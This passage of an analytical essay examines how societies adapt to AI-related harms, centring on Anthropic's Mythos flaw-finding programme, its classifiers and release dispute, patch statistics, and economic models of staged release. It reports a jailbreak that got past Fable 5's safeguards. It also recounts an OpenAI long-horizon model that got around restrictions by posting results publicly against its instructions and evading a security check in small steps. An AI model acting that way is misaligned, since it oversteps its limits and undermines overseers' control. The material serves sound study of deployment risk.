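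Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers check each conversation and pass anything related to hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. The classifiers let Anthropic sell the model to everyone while still restricting its hacking skills.

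On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later it judged its own safeguards strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months had passed since the company thought no existing safeguard was sufficient. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the judgement may have been sound, but outsiders had little way to check what had changed.

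### The US government's part

*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by late June the US government had confirmed that tests of Mythos had uncovered flaws in its secret systems. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before their release.

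Ten days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that the government's standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so the public account of the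 dispute comes mainly from Anthropic, which lost sales because of it.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers.

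The order also interrupted the defenders' head start. American partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some other partners were still without it on June 30. They could presumably use the April version of Mythos, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. But partners in any programme that depends on one company's servers can suddenly lose access.

Anthropic afterwards promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that same month. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The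 Information. Early access may help government testers, who are also defenders, protect federal systems, but hospitals and banks learn little from tests whose results stay secret.

### What the partners found

Mythos found flaws that people and software had missed for decades. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Kapoor and Narayanan had cited such tools as a powerful technology that society absorbed without restrictions. Mythos went beyond what those tools could do, so they are only a partial guide to whether society can absorb it the same way.

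By May 22, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity), according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000, 400 of them serious. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

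These organisations own their code and pay people to repair it. That seems to have mattered more than which model they used. Business customers of a separate product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They managed this mostly because they were fixing their own software.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Its results up to May 22 narrowed at every step:

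1. Mythos reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious.
2. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (91 per cent) were real and that 1,094 (62 per cent) were serious.
3. Anthropic had told the projects about an estimated 530 serious flaws.
4. The projects had patched 75 of those 530.

Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, because most projects were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs. It also thought its count missed some patches that projects had released unannounced. But it accepted that the low number reflected "a genuine problem", since it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

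### Why the later figures disagree

The most quoted criticism of Glasswing came in November from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. His figures came from Anthropic's dashboard of totals and its ledger, a public list of individual findings. By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, and the ledger listed 217 of them as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called this "a staggering failure".

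The share of flaws fixed depends almost entirely on which flaws are in the count.

| Date | Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 75 | 530 serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 14% |
| November 2 | 217 | 37,966 possible flaws of any severity | 0.6% |
| November 30 | 629 | 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects | 12% |

The lowest share is misleading because most of the 37,966 findings were a model's suggestions that nobody outside Anthropic had seen, so the affected projects couldn't have fixed them yet. Reviewers had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

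The ledger also missed many fixes. Anthropic updated it only occasionally, in large batches. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, while the ledger listed 202. By November, he had traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Four weeks later, Anthropic's count of patched flaws had reached 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Volunteers are unlikely to have patched 412 flaws in those four weeks after patching 15 in the previous eight, so poor record-keeping probably explains much of the difference.

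The table's figures also exclude flaws that the partners fixed in their own products. The partners had found most of the serious flaws announced in May, but there is no public total of how many they repaired. One of the few published counts is for Firefox, where 271 were fixed.

Garrity's other criticisms are stronger. The ledger listed 1,654 findings as duplicates of flaws that somebody had already reported, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Duplicate flaws may well have been fixed, which is good for users, but those fixes shouldn't be credited to Mythos. Claude also exaggerated the danger. Among findings that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated by September, Claude classed 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

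Both sides have commercial interests. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers exploit, and its customers would need it less if AI found and fixed everything. Anthropic sells the model. It also can't publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so outsiders had to take many of its early claims on trust. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its written description of the flaw. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the code to check that the company hasn't altered it.

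Nearly eight months after the launch, open-source projects had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic listed, on the most favourable count. That is far better than 0.6 per cent, but still slow for a programme meant to get flaws fixed before similar models spread.

### How volunteers became the bottleneck

Finding a flaw is now the easy part. Somebody must then reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer has to understand the report and design a fix that does not break anything else. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

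Anthropic was only one source of the pressure. By October 25, 2026, people had published 86,430 CVE entries that year, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). The 442 entries that Garrity traced to Anthropic are about 0.5 per cent of that total. That share leaves out thousands of reports that never became entries, but most reports evidently came from other people, many of them using models that anyone could buy or download. Keeping Mythos private therefore did little to reduce the pressure on maintainers.

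Some of them temporarily stopped work. Gascón helps run the office that handles security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript software. The office paused all security operations from September 17 to October 6, following the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, who had taken a break in the summer. Most people who do this work for JavaScript projects are unpaid, and the foundation wanted to make clear that they were entitled to rest. Staff watched for emergencies, but none occurred. The office still disclosed more flaws in September than in any previous month, despite being closed for the second half of it.

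These pauses are a sensible way to keep volunteers from quitting, but nobody repairs ordinary flaws in the meantime, and attackers with the same tools can keep working.

By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000, so that month it offered to send projects its findings without human review (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)). Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects that join get reports sooner, but their maintainers must check them. By early November Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had assessed 25 of the reports he received, rejecting 19 and classing the other six as low in severity (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).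 One project is too few to judge the service by, but checking so many wrong reports is a poor use of a volunteer's time.

GitHub and Microsoft tried the opposite approach in a pilot, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This is easier on maintainers, but the companies need enough people to check the findings.

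Anthropic's funding was also poorly matched to the shortage, because credits for using Claude can help a maintainer draft a patch but don't pay anyone to review it. By August, Anthropic had added a $35 million fund for open-source security to its original commitments, but the fund consisted of these credits. Direct donations came to $4 million, about 3 per cent of the $139 million total.

In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time the company gives projects before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. EconoTimes reported that the change for serious flaws would start in January 2027. The change is understandable, because attackers with good models may find the same flaw while its maintainer works on a patch. But a volunteer with dozens of reports waiting may not finish within thirty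 days, even if the repair itself takes only two weeks.

### Attacks since September

The expected rise in attacks did not appear for months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers had released patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report on November 3, experts still had not seen exploitation increase in step with the number of flaws, but the NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

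Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had in fact seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers who use AI agents to run tools that security testers built to probe their clients' systems. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools against the European Commission in October. The agents are fast, thorough and cheap, but for now they are also noisy and so fairly easy to detect.

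The two November statements may be compatible. Early in the month, officials were looking for attacks that matched the surge in newly found flaws, while the count in the later post covered attacks in which AI helped in any way. The NCSC may also have needed several weeks to recognise a pattern in separate incidents. Either way, the lack of a visible rise on November 3 was weak evidence that attacks had not begun to increase.

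Reported breaches have also risen in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes those that don't, and a single attack on a shared supplier can lead to many reports. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

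The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to free attack software and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos did not affect the open models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. With that lag, a downloadable model as good as the April version of Mythos would arrive in October or November, after a buffer about as long as the 189 days that GPT-2 provided. This is a rough estimate because the lag is an average and individual models vary. Anthropic had predicted in June that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months.

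### Whether the buffer went to the right weaknesses

Glasswing's partners mainly looked for unknown flaws in software that millions of organisations share. According to the NCSC, the autumn's attackers used weaknesses that were not new, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs. The NCSC added in its annual report that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in because victims had not installed available patches. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quoted the agency's conclusion that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

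Defenders therefore used the buffer mostly to address other weaknesses. Apple or the Linux Foundation can fix its own code, but neither can make a local council install the patch or delete an old password. The NHS had the same problem before WannaCry, when some of its organisations hadn't installed a patch that was already available.

Anthropic knew about this gap. In May it advised organisations to install patches faster, require a second proof of identity at login and keep good records of network activity, and it admitted that none of this was new. In June it promised to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to build Mythos into the security products that hospitals and utilities already use. That could reach many more organisations than the first 200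 partners, but the announcement came only weeks before attacks began to rise.

Glasswing's benefits are harder to see than its gaps, because nothing happens when a company repairs a hidden flaw before any attacker finds it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Garrity took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but a successful repair programme would produce the same result. A better test will be possible once attackers have models that can find hidden flaws by themselves. The head start will have worked if the software that Glasswing's partners repaired then suffers fewer successful attacks than similar software outside the programme.

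Governments also used the time. In Britain, a four-week trial of AI tools grew into regular scans of live government systems and found hundreds of possible weaknesses. The NCSC announced £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. These projects deal more directly with exposed organisations than Glasswing did. In November, however, most of that protection was not yet in place, and Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had warned in September that automated defence was not ready to be relied on. An attacker's software gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked, but a defender who acts too quickly may shut down the system they are trying to protect, so a person has to approve each step.

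For this reason, Chismon expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. The NCSC's annual report, like Kapoor and Narayanan, gave the long-term advantage to defenders, because they control their own systems and can change them. But many of the organisations at risk lack the staff to use that advantage.

### The dispute over holding back

Anthropic argued for a delay because it expected models as capable as Mythos to spread within months, some without safeguards, after which almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. If defenders got the model first, they could repair the most important programs in the meantime. Anthropic never proposed to keep the capability private permanently, and it released a restricted version after nine weeks.

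*Beware delaying public deployment*, written around the end of June, argues the opposite. Its main concern is the gap between the models AI companies use internally and those available to everyone else. A company can use a private model to build a more powerful one. If the public sees only older models, people are less able to understand and react to what is coming, and power becomes more concentrated. The essay tentatively concludes that a developer should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. It argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

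The essay argues that limited access like Glasswing's is not enough because it misses most of the benefits of a public release. Outside researchers and businesses would learn something, but society would remain unaware of what the models can do. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that its effect over one to five years is unclear and that it will likely make things worse in the long run, since people would eventually face a larger jump in capabilities.

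Glasswing's record gives this argument mixed support. It bears out the worry about power, since one company decided which organisations got the best defensive tool, the first eleven included several of the richest companies in the world, and one government order could cut off foreign partners. Delaying a model's public release also does nothing to stop it from causing trouble during a company's own tests. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during the companies' security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

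The essay's claim about awareness has less support. Governments and companies reacted strongly to a model that hardly any of them could use. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. The Record reported that the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had spurred many organisations outside the programme to scan their own code with public models. A credible announcement, with evidence from well-known partners, seems to have raised much of the awareness that the essay expected only from a full release. But earlier public releases also helped, by giving security teams models to scan with and practice in using them.

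Wider access to Mythos in April would also have done little for open-source software, which was short of people to check and repair flaws. Maintainers would have received even more reports, and attackers could have found the same flaws. The essay's warnings about takeover and concentrated power concern much more capable systems, so nine weeks of restricted access to one model can't show whether they are right.

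### The dates for Mythos

| Date | Flaw-finding at the level of Mythos |
|---|---|
| Public availability | June 9, 2026, for Fable 5, with hacking work blocked; still open for Anthropic's unrestricted version |
| First documented harm | Still open; the attacks reported since September used known weaknesses |
| First dedicated defence | April 7, 2026, with Project Glasswing |
| Defence reaching most of those exposed | Still open |
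| Measured fall in harm | Still open |

The response lag has been negative so far because defenders started work before anyone had documented an attack that depended on this level of skill. The coverage lag had reached eight months by early December and was still growing. Large software companies got protection first. Users of volunteer-run software have waited longer, and so have schools, hospitals and small public bodies that are slow to install patches.

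## What the nine cases show together

Somebody usually responds quickly to a new technological harm, but most people exposed to it wait years for protection. The table below gives the five dates for all nine cases, with separate rows for threats that followed different paths, such as spam and cloned voices. A dash means the stage has not been reached, the date is unknown, or the stage does not apply. Lags that have not ended are measured up to early December 2026.

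| Case | Public availability | First harm | First defence | Most people protected | Fall in harm | Response lag | Coverage lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Mid-1990s | Mid-1990s | By 1996 | Mid-2000s | After 2009 | Up to 2 years | About 10 years |
| Cloned voices | 2017 | Mar 2019 | Feb 2024 | — | — | 59 months | 34 months so far |
| Internet attacks | 1988 | Nov 1988 | Late 1988 | About 2004 | — | Weeks | About 16 years |
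| Foreign election campaigns | Mid-2000s | Sept 2014 | Dec 2016 | Perhaps 2018 | — | 27 months | 1 to 2 years |
| AI election fakes | Jan 2018 | Sept 2023 | Sept 2019 | — | — | −48 months | 87 months so far |
| Sexual deepfakes | Jan 2018 | Dec 2017 | Feb 2018 | — | — | 2 months | 106 months so far |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | — | Spring 2019 | — | — | — | — |
| Recognising AI-made content | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
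| ChatGPT in schools | Nov 2022 | Dec 2022 | Dec 2022 | — | — | Weeks | 48 months so far |
| Chatbots and distress | 2017 | Dec 2022 | Feb 2023 | — | — | 2 months | 46 months so far |
| Flaw-finding by Mythos | June 2026 | — | Apr 2026 | — | — | Negative so far | 8 months so far |

The median response lag is two months, but this makes adaptation look faster than it was, because some of the first defences were weak. Reddit's ban on sexual deepfakes moved the trade to another website, and Los Angeles dropped its first ban on ChatGPT.

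Protection has reached most of the exposed people in only three of the nine cases. This took about ten years for spam and sixteen for internet attacks. Defences against foreign campaigns to influence elections spread faster, but many of them have since closed or shrunk. A quick law or product fix is therefore poor evidence that a society has adapted, because protection usually takes longer to spread than the fix took to arrive.

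Spam is the only one of the nine cases where anyone has measured a fall in harm, and that measurement is rough. Nobody has kept a consistent count for most of the other threats.

### How far defenders fall behind

If a defence takes L months to reach most of the people exposed and a new capability arrives every D months, defenders trail by about L/D generations. That number depends heavily on what counts as a generation. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. In 2023 the gap was 73 days. *The Release Clock*, by the commentator Segreto, counts releases from seven companies and reports that the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025.

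But a new release does not always bring a new danger. Epoch AI cautions that more frequent releases can look like faster progress when they are not. The investor Tomasz Tunguz counted only large jumps in the top score on a common index and found that they came about 3.5 months apart from November 2025. Epoch AI reports that the top score on another index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an advance as large as the one from o1-mini to o1, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, takes about five months.

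The next table shows what some of the lags would mean at the pace of 2026. Each lag runs from the first documented harm until most people had protection, or until December 2026 if they still lack it.

| Case | Months without protection for most people | Large jumps in that time (one every 3.5 months) | Flagship releases in that time (one every 19 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in schools | 48 so far | 14 | 77 |
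| Chatbots and distress | 48 so far | 14 | 77 |
| Cloned voices | 93 so far | 27 | 149 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 108 so far | 31 | 173 |
| Spam | About 120 | 34 | 192 |

These numbers overstate the problem when a defence works against every generation of model. A family's secret word works against a perfect voice clone as well as a crude one, and a duty to remove sexual deepfakes applies whichever model made them. Schools can also skip generations. A school that writes its first AI policy in 2026 does not need to prepare for the ChatGPT of 2022. The ratio matters most for defences that depend on which tools the attacker uses, such as detectors that became less reliable as text generators improved.

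Small increases in risk can also accumulate while defenders are catching up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that successive open-weight releases can each add a risk that seems acceptable but together add a substantial one. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 5 per cent, the risk would rise by 63 per cent overall (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

### Why some responses were faster

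A few companies that could act for everyone made a large difference in containing spam and patching software. OpenAI likewise restored the earlier GPT-4o within days. But the email providers that contained spam still let payment fraud through, because they cannot easily tell a false invoice from a real one. X could have stopped Grok from undressing strangers in images at any time, yet launched the feature without doing so. A company that can act for everyone also needs a reason to act and a way to recognise the harm.

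Existing laws also sped up the first response. The FCC ruled on cloned voices eighteen days after the New Hampshire robocall, under a statute from 1991. But a law protects few people unless somebody enforces it. South Korea had banned making sexual deepfakes for distribution four years before the Telegram scandal, and Ofcom had still made no finding nine months after it opened its case against X.

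Visible harm often led institutions to act after they had ignored warnings, as WannaCry did in the NHS. But harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for action. Texas passed a law against election deepfakes before anyone had documented a victim, while fake nudes of more than 100,000 women had appeared on Telegram by 2020 without prompting a US federal law.

Influential victims got help sooner. X removed the most-viewed deepfake of Taylor Swift within a day, whereas Elliston Berry waited months, until a senator's office stepped in. Swift's fame did less to help other victims. Senators introduced a bill after the images of her spread, but the House did not vote on it.

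Being able to withdraw a release helps only if the developer is willing to withdraw it. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT at any point in the past four years, but hundreds of millions of people who found it useful would have lost it. Email providers contained spam even though email was impossible to recall. When the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026, defenders also lost access to Mythos 5.

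These explanations work better when applied to the two lags separately. A fast first response needs someone who already has the authority to act and a reason to use it. Coverage depends more on how much each exposed person or organisation has to do. Users had to do almost nothing to get default spam filters and automatic updates, while teachers had to attend training and hospitals had to install patches one by one. Even a defence that takes no effort can come late, since most users waited about a decade for good spam filters.

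### Who waited longest

The people protected last usually depended on an organisation with little money or staff, or had nobody acting for them. High-poverty school districts were more than a year behind richer ones in training teachers. Small public bodies were slow to install patches, and users of volunteer-run software waited for maintainers to write them. Women outside public life had less help against sexual deepfakes than celebrities did. Older people, who reported the largest losses to online crime, still have to judge for themselves whether a voice on the phone is real.

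Some defences harmed new groups of people. AI-writing detectors falsely flagged many essays by people writing in a second language, so schools that relied on them placed part of the burden of adapting to AI on those students.

This pattern makes it less likely that a society learns as a whole. People who write with chatbots every day became good at recognising AI prose, but there is little sign that their skill spread to anyone else. Heavy users get the most practice from early release, but they are often not the people harmed.

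### How much of the learning needed public release

Warnings alone had mixed results. Published research on weak passwords did not stop users from choosing them, and some banks still accepted voiceprints more than a year after OpenAI urged them to stop. But Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led governments and companies to prepare for a model that few of them could use. That warning reached people whose job was to fix software flaws.

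Closed trials answered some important questions, such as whether practising with an ordinary chatbot can lower exam scores. But their results can be misleading, as when a small group of trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Another option is to let a limited group use a system for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but the new model often kept looking for a way around the restriction. In one case it posted results on a public website even though its instructions had limited it to an internal channel. In another, it got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

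OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

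OpenAI presents this case as support for iterative deployment. It is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but OpenAI found these faults without releasing the model to the public. The case supports limited use followed by a pause much more than it supports early public release. Limited use also has risks, since outsiders copied the posted method before OpenAI took it down. Use by a company's staff is also unlikely to show how a model affects a lonely teenager or a badly run school.

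Public use provided some things that would have been hard to get otherwise. Spam filters needed huge numbers of real messages, and estimates of how many chatbot users show signs of suicidal planning needed a very large population. ChatGPT's popularity also made schools pay attention after they had ignored GPT-3. But public use has mostly helped people notice harms and want to act on them, and has done less to produce or spread defences that work.

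### What economic models add

Economists have studied the same choice mathematically. Their answers depend mainly on whether people learn about a technology's harms by using it or simply as time passes.

#### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, imagines a planner who chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. The argument has four steps:

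1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. There is a probability μ that AI is harmful, in which case each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b.
2. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this after the first period equals the share of society that adopted it, x. Full adoption is certain to reveal the harm, and no adoption reveals nothing.
3. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident. The estimated probability of harm falls from μ to μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).
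4. In the second period, the planner adopts AI fully if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage. If harm has appeared, the planner abandons AI, provided that adoption is reversible.

A planner who could not learn would adopt AI only if b > μd. Learning makes adoption more attractive. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period and δ(1 − μ)b in the second, where δ is the weight the planner puts on the future. The total is positive when μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his expression for total value leads to a plus.) A planner may therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

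Irreversibility changes this, because the planner cannot reduce adoption after discovering harm. As long as the planner would go on to full adoption if no harm appeared, the total value is (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x). The last term, the value of learning, is largest when half of society adopts AI. It is zero when nobody adopts, because there is nothing to learn from, and when everybody does, because it is too late to act on what was learned.

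The illustration below shows the best level of adoption in the first period, assuming invented values of 1 for the benefit, 4 for the damage and 0.9 for the weight on the future.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
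| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner slows down. A mildly pessimistic one tries AI on a limited scale, and a more pessimistic one does not adopt it at all.

Most of the nine cases are closer to the irreversible column. Even where a company could withdraw its product, the harm usually continued for years, whereas the planner in Gans's model can end it at the start of the next period. The model therefore most strongly supports immediate full release in cases like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could undo within days. Gans's Project Syndicate article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments for harms that may be hard to reverse.

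He has a good reason to doubt that laboratory tests can replace real use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. A school trial that measures a chatbot's effects on one class cannot show how teaching changes when every student has a chatbot.

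Gans also finds that early release and investment in resilience are substitutes if adoption is reversible. When society can limit the damage from AI by other means, it gains less from discovering the damage early, so the case for speeding up adoption to learn is weaker. This result is awkward for OpenAI, which wants both early release and heavy investment in resilience.

#### Learning by waiting

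In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume instead that knowledge grows with time, regardless of how many people use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors could not then switch back. A more capable technology would do more damage.

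Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should start with the least dangerous sectors and add others later. In the paper's main example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points, because faster improvement also raises the damage from a disaster.

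In this model, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. X and xAI's behaviour over Grok fits that prediction. But the long timetable depends on assuming that people learn nothing from using the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how fast to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down, and it may know more about the dangers than the regulator does. If the regulator wants the best guarantee against the worst case, it should set a speed limit and adjust it as evidence arrives from use and from the passage of time. The limit leaves a company free to go slower if it privately learns of a danger, while preventing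 a company that cares too little about harm to others from going faster.

This resembles a staged release in which the timing of the next step depends on evidence rather than a fixed calendar. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slower scaling can also allow more time to build defences. The model does not specify what the limit for AI should be, and a regulator would need to see what companies are doing and be able to stop them.

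### When early release pays for itself

Suppose early release causes harm h per month for the L months it takes most people to get protection. Suppose it also prepares society for a larger threat, which causes harm H per month, and protects people from that threat s months sooner. Early release then reduces total harm only if H × s is greater than h × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first system does 10 units of harm a month for 48 months and the later threat does 100 units a month. The first system does 480 units of harm in total, so the experience has to shorten the later delay by more than 4.8 months to outweigh this. If there is only an even chance that the lessons will apply to the later threat, the reduction has to be more than 9.6 months. Any months that a warning or a closed trial would also have cut from the delay do not count.

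Competition can make release look better. If a rival would have released the same capability six months later, the first developer's decision adds only six months of harm, or 60 units. The experience gained then has to save just over half a month to offset that harm. But the learning would also have started with the rival's release, so going first probably gains at most about six months of preparation.

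None of the nine cases provides a reliable value for s. GPT-2 should have been a good opportunity to prepare for stronger text generators, but the detectors built for it soon fell behind, and schools were still unprepared for ChatGPT. The NHS improved its checks after WannaCry, but nobody knows how much sooner this protected patients from later attacks. The calculation also treats harm to one person as acceptable if it protects another, and the people in Grok's pictures never agreed to that.

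### Harms that leave no second chance

The nine harms are a biased sample because societies survived all of them. If a technology had destroyed a society, nobody there would be left to include it in a comparison. Even without this bias, nine survivals would not be very reassuring. If each new threat had a 28 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, nine in a row would still pass without one about 5 per cent of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

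John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued that if this method is enough to make AI safe, people will probably manage, so safety research should concentrate on situations where it fails. One is a first failure too large for anyone to correct. Another is a problem that nobody notices, perhaps because developers trained the system to produce results that people like.

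Milder versions of the unnoticed problem have already occurred. The Turkish students who did worse after practising with a chatbot did not think they had learned less. Users' approval helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI's long-running model sometimes stated openly that it was evading a check, which helped investigators. A model that concealed this would have been much harder to correct.

Wentworth's argument is compatible with learning from use where failures are visible and limited, as most were in the nine cases. But it does mean that success with spam or software flaws is weak evidence about a system that could cause an irreversible disaster the first time it fails. For such a system, developers would have to rely on tests, theory and restricted access before release.

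### Measuring whether a society is ready

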